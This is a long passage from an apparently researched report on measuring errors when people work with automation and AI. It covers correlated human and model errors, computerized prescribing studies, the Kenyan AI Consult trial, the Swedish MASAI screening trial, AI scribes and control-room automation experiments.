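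Nuclear engineers use an equivalent formula to estimate how likely an operator is to fail at one step after failing at the previous one. Their standard handbook, from 1983, sets the degree of dependence between steps at 5%, 14.3% or 50% when it is neither zero nor complete. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that these values never had a documented basis. Their own estimates, from students running a simulated reactor, ranged from about 20% to 100%. These estimates are rough because each comes from 12 to 16 runs, and they may be too high because every pair of steps listed had failed together at least once.

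In several comparisons, the correlation between people's errors and AI models' errors was about 0.3. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), 136 lay people and four AI models tried to tell real photographs, of the kind submitted in civil disputes, from AI-made versions. The correlation between people's correctness and each model's ranged from 0.26 to 0.34. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five older language models on 2,133 written cases. Physicians failed to list the right diagnosis in 49% of all cases, but in 62% to 70% of the cases that a given model missed, which implies a correlation of about 0.3.

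AI and human errors overlap less in breast screening. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two AI models on cancers that two radiologists had overlooked in an earlier scan. The models missed 17% and 20% of these, compared with 10% and 13% of the cancers that screening had caught. The models would therefore have found most of the cancers the radiologists overlooked, but they were about 1.6 times as likely to miss those as the ones screening had caught.

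AI models' errors overlap with one another much more. In the photograph study, the correlations between models were 0.66 to 0.84, and all four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with the 9.9% expected if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the overlap is larger among more accurate models. A second AI model is therefore probably a weaker check on the first than a person with the same miss rate.

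All these people and models worked separately, but the overlap can grow when one sees the other's answer. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a trial in which an AI that answered second repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. People are affected too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI's two candidate answers got no meaningful help from them on questions the AI got wrong. A reviewer may then mistake agreement for independent confirmation, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models as counting the same evidence twice.

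### Does the case for human–AI pairs depend on independence?

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes the optimistic argument that an AI which misses three hazards in ten can still make a laboratory safer if it catches some that the researcher overlooks. The paper responds to Zhou and colleagues, who tested AI models on laboratory safety and judged them unsafe to deploy because they did not exceed 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour expects the AI's errors to be largely uncorrelated with the researcher's, because researchers miss hazards when they are tired, absorbed in something else or used to cutting corners, and a language model does not get tired.

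Radpour's estimates come from multiplying the two miss rates, which is correct only if the errors are fully independent. For unequal miss rates p and q, the general formula is pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)). With a correlation of 0.3, it gives these results:

| Researcher finds | AI finds | Both miss, by Radpour's estimate | Both miss, at a correlation of 0.3 | Gain over the researcher alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
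| 80% | 60% | 8% | 13.9% | 6.1 points instead of 12 |
| 80% | 70% | 6% | 11.5% | 8.5 points instead of 14 |
| 50% (tired, on a night shift) | 70% | 15% | 21.9% | 28.1 points instead of 35 |

For a rested researcher, correlation removes 40% to 50% of Radpour's promised gain. No amount of correlation could turn the gain into a loss, as long as the researcher looks as carefully as before and doesn't let the AI talk them out of a hazard they have spotted.

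Whether errors rise or fall depends on what the researcher does once the AI is there. Radpour acknowledges this, and calls uncritical deference to wrong AI outputs part of the most dangerous regime, but leaves it out of the calculation. The researcher could become fairly careless before the pair did worse than the researcher used to do alone. If the AI finds 70% of hazards and its errors are independent of the researcher's, the share the researcher finds could drop from 80% to 33% before that happened. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the limit is about 56%.

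Both limits assume that the researcher acts on every correct warning. If the researcher acts on only half of them, an AI that catches 70% of hazards effectively catches 35%, and 13% of hazards get through instead of 6%, even if the errors are independent. Radpour treats false alarms only as friction, but people who get too many of them may start ignoring real warnings.

Radpour's reason for expecting little correlation is also weaker than it looks. A tired researcher and a language model can overlook the same build-up of static for different reasons. The model, for example, might miss it because the written procedure never mentions it. Radpour also cites clinical studies in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is evidence that clinicians did better with AI than without it, but that could happen even if the clinicians' and the AI's errors were correlated, as long as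 the AI was accurate enough.

In Radpour's laboratory, the AI looks for hazards alongside a person. If an AI instead drafts and a person reviews, the number of errors that escape is the AI's error count times the reviewer's miss rate on those errors. Ghanem suggests comparing that miss rate with the reviewer's miss rate on errors planted by someone else. Suppose the assistant in the invented office makes 200 drafting errors a month, and reviewers miss 70% of them but only 50% of planted errors. A manager who tested the reviewers only with planted errors would expect 100 drafting errors a month to escape, when the real number is 140.

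### What spoils real measurements

The error rates in the invented office are exact. Real organizations mostly know only what people report, and reports can change far more than errors do. *Improving error reporting at the ICU* describes an intensive-care unit that added an "incident button" to its patient records and got as many reports of adverse drug events in 12 weeks as in the previous 12 months. In *Medical error reporting software program development*, Unal and Intepeler (2020) replaced a written reporting system in a hospital's children's units with an anonymous online one, and the reporting rate for medication errors rose by 234%. An AI assistant that logs every draft and correction could make an office look worse in the same way. It could also make the office look better if clerks stop writing up mistakes that they now fix on the screen.

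The definition of an error also affects the measured rate. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* found diagnostic errors in 15% of patients, while a recent study with similar methods found 7%. The paper suggests that its review process and broader definition may explain some of the gap. That gap is much larger than the invented assistant's benefit, a fall of a fifth.

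An office can avoid both problems by having the same people recheck random samples of old and new documents, without telling them which are which. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% wrong to 1.4%, at the usual significance level, the office would need about 7,300 documents of each kind. Showing that two checkers are independent takes even more cases. Amoei and colleagues propose an audit for this and calculate that at error rates of 7.5% and 9.5%, a truly independent pair would pass only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000.

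Before-and-after studies have no control group, so they cannot separate the effect of the system from everything else that changed. *Implementing a New Electronic Health Record System in a University Hospital* describes a rise in reported medication errors after the hospital switched systems. Some of the problems were new, and others were old ones that had become visible. Meanwhile, the pandemic reduced reporting and the hospital changed its error categories. Also, if managers buy an assistant after an unusually bad year, errors will probably fall the next year whether or not the assistant works. Assigning documents or teams to the assistant at random avoids most of these difficulties.

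Even a well-run trial may count the wrong thing. Mistakes in a process are easier to count than harm, but reducing them does not always reduce harm. In a Kenyan trial, the process improved but patients' outcomes did not change. Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* and found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently. Counts also hide severity, because a simple tally of missed cancers would treat a small one the same as a large one. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, which looked at 26 breast cancers, those that only the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that only people missed.

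Rare disasters are the hardest to measure. All of Knight and Leveson's programs had passed 200 test cases before the main experiment. One remaining fault then caused 607 failures in a million tests, and a fault that rare has only about an 11% chance of showing up in 200 tests.

The invented office has the same problem with its setup error. A one-year trial has an 89% chance of containing no bad month, so most such trials would show an average of about 140 escaped errors when the true average is 160. The trial would have to last about 25 years to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad month. Twenty-five offices could collect as much data in one year, unless they all used the same vendor, since one faulty update could hit them all at once. A quicker test would be to connect the wrong rate table on purpose, in a test copy of the system, and see whether anybody notices.

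## What happened to errors in hospitals?

Most offices never count their mistakes, but many hospitals already have a pharmacist review prescriptions, so researchers can compare error rates before and after a change. They have studied computerized order entry most closely. A doctor chooses the drug, dose and timing on a screen instead of writing a prescription by hand, and the order goes to the pharmacy and the nurses. Many of these systems also fill in a usual dose or warn about allergies and dangerous combinations. None of this required AI, but doctors accepted the system's suggestions and dismissed its warnings, much as they now do with AI assistants.

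### New ways to prescribe the wrong dose

Early studies reported that computerized order entry prevented up to 81% of medication errors. Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005), in *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, looked instead for errors that it encouraged. At a 750-bed teaching hospital, they observed and interviewed doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and surveyed 261 junior doctors. They identified 22 ways the system made medication errors more likely.

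One error involved the doses listed on the screen. Doctors used them to judge what a low dose would be for drugs they rarely prescribed, and 73% had done this in the previous three months. But the list reflected what the pharmacy stocked. If the usual dose was 20 or 30 mg and the pharmacy bought 10 mg tablets, the screen showed 10 mg, and some doctors ordered that dose.

Another error involved antibiotics, which needed fresh approval after three days. A reminder sticker went on the patient's paper chart on the second day, but doctors were ordering from the electronic chart and missed it, so the treatment lapsed. In the survey, 83% of respondents had seen a gap in antibiotic treatment for this reason in the previous three months.

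In both cases a doctor made the last mistake, but a latent condition led to it. Somebody had put a stock list where doctors expected medical guidance, and nobody had moved the reminder when ordering moved. The system also changed who checked for errors. It showed allergy warnings only after a doctor had placed an order, and doctors said this encouraged them to leave allergy checks to pharmacists.

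Koppel and colleagues did not count errors from when the hospital used paper, so they could not say whether it made more errors with the software. Much of their evidence came from doctors' memories, and the survey covered only 10 of the 22 risks. According to the abstract, three quarters of doctors had seen each risk, but the figures in the paper's table range from 51% to 92%. The software was old, with mostly monochrome screens, and it often crashed two or three times a week.

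Some of these problems persisted in newer systems. *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* (Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox, 2020) reports interviews with 23 prescribers at an English hospital with its own, more modern system. Eighteen of them mentioned choosing the wrong item from a drop-down list. One doctor described a patient who took 10 mg of the muscle relaxant baclofen once a day. When staff switched the patient from tablets to liquid, the system filled in its default of 5 mg three times a day.

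### Deaths after a rollout

In the same year as Koppel's study, *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) reported a higher death rate at a children's hospital in Pittsburgh after it introduced order entry. The study covered children whom other hospitals had transferred there for specialist care. In the 13 months before the introduction, 39 of 1,394 died (2.8%), compared with 36 of 548 (6.6%) in the five months afterwards. After adjustment for other differences between the children, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the introduction (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

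The additional deaths were probably caused by delay. Han and colleagues reported that orders took longer to enter and that staff could no longer enter them before a very sick child arrived. A late order can still be correct, so a pharmacist who checked these prescriptions for mistakes might have found fewer than before, even though more children died.

Five months of data from one hospital is weak evidence, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Later hospitals did not see the same rise. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) found no change in deaths in a children's intensive-care unit during the 13 months after its rollout. That hospital had learned from the earlier problems, so it prepared standard sets of orders to save time, kept a way to get drugs in an emergency without the computer, and told doctors and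 nurses to keep talking face to face. At a New York hospital, 3.2% of children in intensive care died before order entry and 2.4% after, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Friedman (2010), writing for Stanford's medical school, reported that hospital-wide deaths at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital in California fell by 20% in the 18 months after order entry began in 2007. The confidence interval ran from 0.8% to 40%, and the hospital had other safety projects under way. It would be rash to credit the software with the whole fall, or to blame it for every extra death in Pittsburgh.

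The four results fit the high-reliability view that an organization's practices matter, though the hospitals also differed in their patients, staff and years studied. The Pittsburgh result shows that anyone counting errors should also measure the speed of treatment, because a system that prevents wrong orders can still harm patients by delaying correct ones.

### Did prescribing errors fall?

Two intensive-care units, in London and in Ghent, Belgium, counted errors made on paper and on computer. For *Medication errors* (Shulman, Singer and colleagues, 2005), the London unit's pharmacist recorded every error he found during his normal checks. He found 69 errors in 1,036 handwritten prescriptions (6.7%) and 117 in 2,429 computerized ones (4.8%). The computerized rate declined over the months after the switch to computers.

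All three errors that could have killed a patient or caused permanent harm were made on the computer, though a nurse or pharmacist caught each one. In one case, a doctor using drop-down menus ordered 7 mg of diamorphine per kilogram of body weight instead of 7 mg in total, which could have meant a 70-fold overdose. Shulman and colleagues concluded that the system had removed many minor errors but introduced new ones that might be more serious.

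Three cases are too few to establish that serious errors became more common. The pharmacist checked more than twice as many computerized prescriptions as handwritten ones, so even if such errors were equally likely under both systems, there would be about a 34% chance that all three would fall in the computerized period. The diamorphine case shows how one wrong click on a menu can produce a large error, but not how often such an error replaces an equally dangerous handwritten one.

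The Ghent study, *Impact of computerized physician order entry on medication prescription errors* (Colpaert, Claus and colleagues, 2006), had a stronger design. It compared paper and computerized parts of one intensive-care unit during the same five weeks. An independent nurse assigned patients at random, the same doctors rotated through both parts, and the panel that judged severity did not know which system each error came from. The computerized part, which had been running for ten months, had an error rate of 3.4%, compared with 27.0% on paper.

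| Error in Ghent | Paper (1,224 prescriptions) | Computer (1,286 prescriptions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could not have caused harm | 225 | 9 |
| Could have caused harm, but someone caught it | 46 | 12 |
| Could have caused harm, and nobody caught it | 48 | 21 |
| Harmed the patient | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 331 | 44 |

Most of the fall came from trivial errors such as illegible or incomplete orders. But errors that could have caused harm, or did, also fell, from 106 to 35. Staff caught 43% of these errors in paper orders and 34% in computer orders. With so few cases, the drop in the catch rate may be due to chance. Even if it was real, far fewer errors went uncaught because there were fewer to begin with.

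Ghent had new kinds of error too. Duplicate prescriptions became more common, and someone ordered ten times the right dose of a beta-blocker, a heart drug, before the pharmacist intervened. The designers had avoided one of London's problems by giving doctors ready-made prescriptions instead of menus for building their own. Colpaert and colleagues thought that two of London's three gravest errors could not have happened on their system.

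The two units' error rates with paper prescribing differ by a factor of four, probably more because they defined errors differently than because their doctors performed differently. Ghent counted abbreviated drug names as errors, but London did not. London counted missing electronic signatures as errors, even though its system recorded who had prescribed the drug. These made up a third of its errors with computerized prescribing.

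*The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* (Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues, 2014) pooled 16 studies from adult hospital care, including both of these. With order entry, medication errors occurred at 46% of the rate with paper orders (95% confidence interval 35% to 60%). In the six studies that also counted injuries from medication errors, the injuries occurred at 47% of the rate with paper orders (31% to 71%). The review left out illegible and incomplete orders where it could, so better legibility does not explain the result.

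The estimate supports a real reduction in errors, but the size of that reduction is uncertain. Thirteen of the 16 studies only compared one period with a later one. Error rates also fell more in hospitals where they were higher at the start. Those hospitals may have had more room to improve, or some of them may have begun counting in an unusually bad period.

Even when errors fall on average across hospitals, an individual hospital can add more errors than it removes. *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* (2012), a study of two Australian hospitals, sorted errors by whether the new system had helped to cause them. On the wards that introduced the systems, clinical errors, such as a wrong drug or dose, rose from 1.02 to 1.39 per admission. Without the system-related errors, the rate would have been 0.83, so the wards had reduced the old kinds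 of clinical error by about a fifth but added a larger number of new ones. Only 3% of the system-related errors were serious, so the total harm may not have risen.

### Four years at a children's hospital

Error rates soon after a rollout may be a poor guide to later ones. The longest detailed record comes from an Australian children's hospital. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022) randomly chose the order in which eight groups switched from paper to computer, so some groups were still using paper while others used the computer. Reviewers checked more than 26,000 prescriptions from this stage.

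In the first 70 days of computerized prescribing, the overall rate of clinical errors hardly changed. But the rate of errors that could have caused at least temporary harm requiring treatment rose by 62%, after adjustment for patients' ages and other differences. A year later, the overall error rate was 36% lower than with paper prescribing, but the rate of potentially harmful errors had only returned to about its original level.

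Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, went back to the potentially harmful errors and added a sample from four years after the rollout. Two pharmacists decided independently whether the system's design or use had probably contributed to each one. Combining the two papers' counts gives these rates per 100 prescriptions:

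| Period | All potentially harmful errors | Related to the system | Other | Share related to the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper | 3.7 | none | 3.7 | none |
| First 70 days | 4.7 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 31% |
| After one year | 3.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 26% |
| After four years | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 43% |

By the fourth year, potentially harmful errors had fallen by about 30% from the rate when the hospital used paper, and 43% of the remaining errors came from the system. The system's share, shown in the last column, rose mostly because other errors had become rarer, so the increase alone doesn't show that the technology was becoming more dangerous. These rates are not adjusted for differences between patients, and only the comparison with the first 70 days used random assignment. Other improvements at the hospital may account for some of the later fall.

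Errors related to the system persisted as staff got used to it. They dropped in the first year, but by the fourth their rate was no longer clearly different from the starting rate. They made up 21 of the 26 errors that pharmacists rated as having major potential harm in the four-year sample. The most common cause throughout was a way of working that the computer required but paper had not. For example, a doctor who meant to prescribe a drug for a patient to take home could order it for the ward by mistake. Five years after the rollout, the pharmacists re-entered the faulty orders in a test copy of the system, and the system offered help against only a third of the errors.

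### Warnings, barcodes and the people who catch errors

Order-entry systems warn doctors about possible mistakes, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of warnings. Many of the warnings were irrelevant. A patient might already have taken the drug safely, or the doctor might plan to monitor the risk. Reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

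Dismissing a warning is an error only if the doctor should have heeded it. But prescribers told Alshahrani and colleagues that they saw so many warnings that they clicked them away without thinking. Some also said they had become complacent because they expected the system to stop a dangerous order, so the same doctor can rely on the warnings while ignoring them.

Barcode scanning is meant to catch medication errors at the bedside. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and the computer checks that they match. *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) reports that nurses in Dutch hospitals departed from the procedure in 66% of the cases examined. Medication errors were more common when nurses used these workarounds. The workarounds may have caused some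 of the errors, but a rushed shift or a barcode that will not scan could also lead to both. Either way, a hospital cannot assume that it gets the full benefit of the check.

Nurses also correct many of the computer's failures without leaving a record. In *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU*, Cho, Park and colleagues (2014) studied ten groups of drugs in two Korean intensive-care units that had used order entry for years. More than half of the 534 prescriptions had at least one error, but about 94% of the errors were missing information, most often how to give the drug. Nurses filled these gaps by following the unit's protocol, and they intercepted about 93% of all errors.

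Nurses did much worse when the order was ambiguous. They dealt properly with only eight of 16 such errors, and patients received overdoses of furosemide, a drug that makes the body shed water. When nurses gave a drug correctly despite a faulty prescription, they often recorded that they had given it as prescribed. A manager reading the charts would therefore have learned little about either the doctor's error or the nurse's correction.

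The Australian children's hospital had a far lower catch rate. Patients' records contained evidence that staff had detected 9.3% of clinical prescribing errors before the switch from paper and 17.3% a year after it, though staff may have caught others without recording them. The gap between 17% and 93% also reflects the kind of error, since a nurse can see that a field is blank but may have no reason to question a plausible wrong dose. An AI assistant that fills in every field would remove many errors that nurses catch easily and leave the plausible ones.

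### AI Consult in Kenya

The closest equivalent to these studies for a modern AI assistant comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, checks the clinician's work by reading their notes during a visit and responding with a green, yellow or red signal. Green means the tool found no concerns. Red means it found a possible safety problem, which the clinician must look at but may still reject.

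*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who had not treated the patients reviewed records from a sample of the visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so most of the errors remained. The tool ran on GPT-4o, a much weaker model than those now available.

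The effect depended on how Penda introduced the tool. At first the software did little, much like the drug warnings that doctors clicked away. Clinicians who could see its red signals left problems unresolved in more than a third of visits, about the same share as clinicians who could not. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others, measured how often each clinician left a red signal unresolved, and rewarded improvement. The share fell to about a fifth among clinicians with the tool and did not fall among those without it. Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red signals, so some may have learned from it.

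Reviewers judged errors from the notes, so some of the apparent improvement could be better record-keeping. AI Consult comments on notes, and a clinician who follows its advice may write down a symptom that a colleague without the tool asked about but did not record. When asked afterwards, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

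A trial at Penda, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, tested whether the tool helped patients. The trial was cluster-randomized, meaning researchers assigned whole groups rather than individual patients to the tool or to ordinary care. Notes and treatment plans were better with the tool, but treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% in the ordinary-care group.

The trial provides no evidence that better notes and plans made patients recover more often. But the two results can both be true, for several reasons.

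Many people who visit a primary-care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. Prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold is a treatment error, but the patient will still recover. Other errors cause harm slowly. If a clinician overlooks high blood pressure, the patient may have a stroke years later, long after a trial's researchers have stopped asking how the patient feels.

Treatment failures were also so rare that a modest benefit would be hard to detect. If the tool cut them by 16%, from 2.0% to about 1.7%, a trial that randomized individual patients would need about 28,000 in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that randomizes whole groups of patients usually needs more. The real effect would probably be smaller. If clinicians' errors caused one in five failures and the tool prevented 13% of those, the failure rate would fall only from 2.0% to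 1.95%.

A difference of two patients in 1,000 against the tool is also weak evidence that it harmed anyone, but it does not rule out a small harm. Clinicians might, for instance, have followed some bad advice, as doctors do in experiments that deliberately give them wrong AI answers. If so, the tool could have removed many harmless errors and added a few damaging ones, as Shulman and colleagues feared in London. To find out, reviewers would have to trace the failures back to what the clinician decided and what the AI had advised.

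### Breast screening in Sweden

In MASAI, a Swedish trial, AI helped determine how many radiologists read each screening mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every one. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

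The trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. *The Lancet* published the final results in 2026. Together with the trial's earlier reports, they give these figures:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
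| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Radiologists missed some of these cancers on the earlier image, while others grew quickly afterwards. The interval cancer rate is therefore an imperfect measure of escaped errors, but a much better one than the number of cancers found.

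The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced them. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and they could. The clinics therefore eliminated nearly half of the human readings without a large increase in interval cancers.

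Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light in that time. Finding them early may save some women from a worse cancer later, but others may have had a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused problems, and treating it would do only harm. The trial has not followed the women for long enough to tell these cases apart.

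MASAI is better evidence about total errors than the Penda trial because its main outcome is closely tied to the error. A missed cancer often becomes an interval cancer, whereas a wrong treatment plan in primary care often has no visible result. The comparison also includes any mistakes the AI caused. If a radiologist looked less carefully at an image because the AI had given it a low score, and missed a tumour, that cancer counted against the AI group.

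The trial tested one AI system with experienced radiologists in one part of Sweden. A clinic could get a different result if it chose a different cut-off for the second reading or installed an update that changed the scores. The trial also did not test whether years of using the AI would make radiologists worse at reading without it, a concern that a study of colonoscopy has raised.

### Notes that write themselves

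AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the medical note, which the doctor then reviews and signs. The doctor is in the same position as the pension clerk, but was present for the conversation and can check the draft against memory. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes to Alleviate the Burden of Clinical Documentation* (Tierney et al., 2024) describes the use of scribes across a large Californian medical group. The drafts scored well overall, but some contained mistakes that could have mattered. In one case, a doctor had talked about scheduling a prostate examination, and the draft recorded it as done.

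In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians compared 450 AI-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, sentence by sentence. They found that 191 of the notes' 12,999 sentences (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support, and they rated 44% of these as major errors. They also judged that the notes had wrongly left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts.

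A typical note had about 29 sentences, so a rate of 1.47% means roughly two unsupported statements for every five notes. The figures combine 18 versions of the software, some much worse than others. With better instructions to the model, major errors fell below the rates that earlier studies had reported for notes written by people. That comparison across studies is rough, but doctors writing from memory at the end of a long day also leave things out and make mistakes.

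All these errors were in drafts. The number that reach the medical record depends on how often doctors catch them, which the usual measures of editing do not show. A doctor may rewrite half a draft only to change its style, or prevent an overdose by changing one word. If a doctor signs a draft unchanged, it may have been perfect, or the doctor may not have read it. Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch, because nothing on the page reminds the doctor of what is missing.

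*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested two commercial scribes. One cut the time doctors spent on notes by about a tenth compared with the control group, and the other made no clear difference. In a survey, doctors said that the scribes' drafts "occasionally" contained inaccuracies that mattered clinically, though they could report only those they had noticed.

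None of these three studies measured what share of wrong statements doctors removed before signing. Researchers could measure this without planting errors by comparing the recording, the AI draft and the signed note for a random sample of visits. They could also check whether AI scribes make the finished record more accurate by comparing recordings with signed notes from visits where the doctor wrote the note alone. For now, some hospitals rely on the doctor's sign-off to make AI scribes safe, although nobody has published what share of errors it catches in ordinary use.

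## Does automation make control-room operators worse at handling failures?

Doctors who prescribe by computer still choose each drug, but operators of power stations, railways and electricity grids often leave routine work to automation for long stretches and step in when something goes wrong. Many researchers believe that this improves routine performance but makes operators worse at handling failures. Good experimental evidence supports the first claim. Evidence for the second comes mostly from laboratory studies of students, and the best-known test with licensed nuclear operators did not find the effect.

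### The lumberjack effect

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. It is the claim that a higher degree of automation improves performance and lightens the workload while the system works, but makes performance worse when it fails. They think the harm comes from a loss of situation awareness, meaning the operator's grasp of what the system is doing and will do next. For example, a highly automated navigation aid should make a surgeon faster and more accurate than a simple one would, but do more damage if it makes an error.

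The degree of automation is how much of a task, from gathering information to acting, the machine does. Researchers usually divide a task into four stages. In the pension office, they would look like this:

- Gathering information: the assistant pulls the member's dates and salary from the file.
- Analysing it: the assistant works out which pension rules apply.
- Choosing an action: the assistant recommends an amount to pay.
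- Acting: the assistant sends the letter and starts the payment.

A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage. This definition ranks most systems, but it doesn't measure how much more automated one is than another.

Wickens, Onnasch and two coauthors tested the claim in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions once by degree of automation and once by outcome, counting two outcomes as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the outcome rose with every increase in automation and −1 if it fell with every increase.

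| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that operators reported | 12 | −0.24 |

All of these except the workload result were statistically significant. But the correlations measure how consistently an outcome rose or fell, not by how much. An experiment in which automation tripled the number of botched takeovers could have the same correlation as one in which it added a few per cent.

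The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments that compared a system that only informed people with one that also chose what to do. The correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers therefore advised keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever takeovers are a serious concern. This advice has thin support as a rule for designing control rooms, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from a Berlin group that included two of the meta-analysis's authors.

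Even if the lumberjack effect is real, automation can reduce total errors. Suppose operators mishandle 4% of tasks by hand. With automation, they mishandle 2% of tasks when it works and 50% when it fails. Automation then reduces total errors if it fails on fewer than about one task in 24. If each mishandled failure does ten times as much damage as an ordinary error, automation reduces total damage only if it fails on fewer than about one task in 250. The meta-analysis provides none of the numbers needed for this calculation.

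### A test with licensed operators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study how people work with automation in nuclear plants, doubted that the results applied to experts. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. More automation improved routine performance in one of those four, worsened it in another and made no significant difference in the other two. Only one of the four, which tested air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no significant difference.

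These results are weak evidence against the lumberjack effect because some of the experiments were very small. One had six participants, and another had three for each degree of automation. With so few people, even a large effect can easily fail to reach significance, and the ranking method counts it as no effect.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) provides a better test by analysing an experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Eight licensed crews of three worked in a simulator of a whole nuclear control room. They used a computerized procedure system, which guides operators through the steps of a written procedure. Every crew used four versions of the system, one manual and three with increasing automation.

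Each session went through three phases:

1. The crew spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system, which involved opening and closing 16 small valves. One failed and left a larger relief valve stuck open, much as at Three Mile Island.
2. A leak, an electrical fault or a similar disturbance brought the relief system into use, and the valve stuck again.
3. The reactor shut down automatically, and the crew faced the stuck valve a third time.

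Each time, the crew was supposed to close a second valve that blocks the stuck one. The researchers measured how quickly the crews responded and how well they handled the task. The operators rated their own workload and, after each session, how important various readings had been. The researchers scored the operators' situation awareness by comparing the importance ratings with experts' answers.

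The degree of automation did not significantly affect response time, task performance or workload. Situation awareness was better with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But with the more automated versions, operators reported more trouble cooperating with the system and staying involved in the work.

Two related experiments also did not find the expected harm. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning describe a French simulator study in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient without worsening performance after a failure. Most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they could ignore the procedure system. In a 2009 study at Halden, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. Researchers identified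 17 of 144 observations in which the operators had probably lost track of the plant's state. After experts reviewed these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that performance had not fallen as expected.

### What counts as a failure?

Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the Halden experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. Their main objection was that the procedure system kept working when a valve failed. A working system that helps crews manage faults might well improve their response to a stuck valve. They argued that the experimenters should have made the procedure system disappear, recommend a wrong step or fail to report a problem.

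They made four other objections:

- The awareness measure tested the wrong knowledge. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
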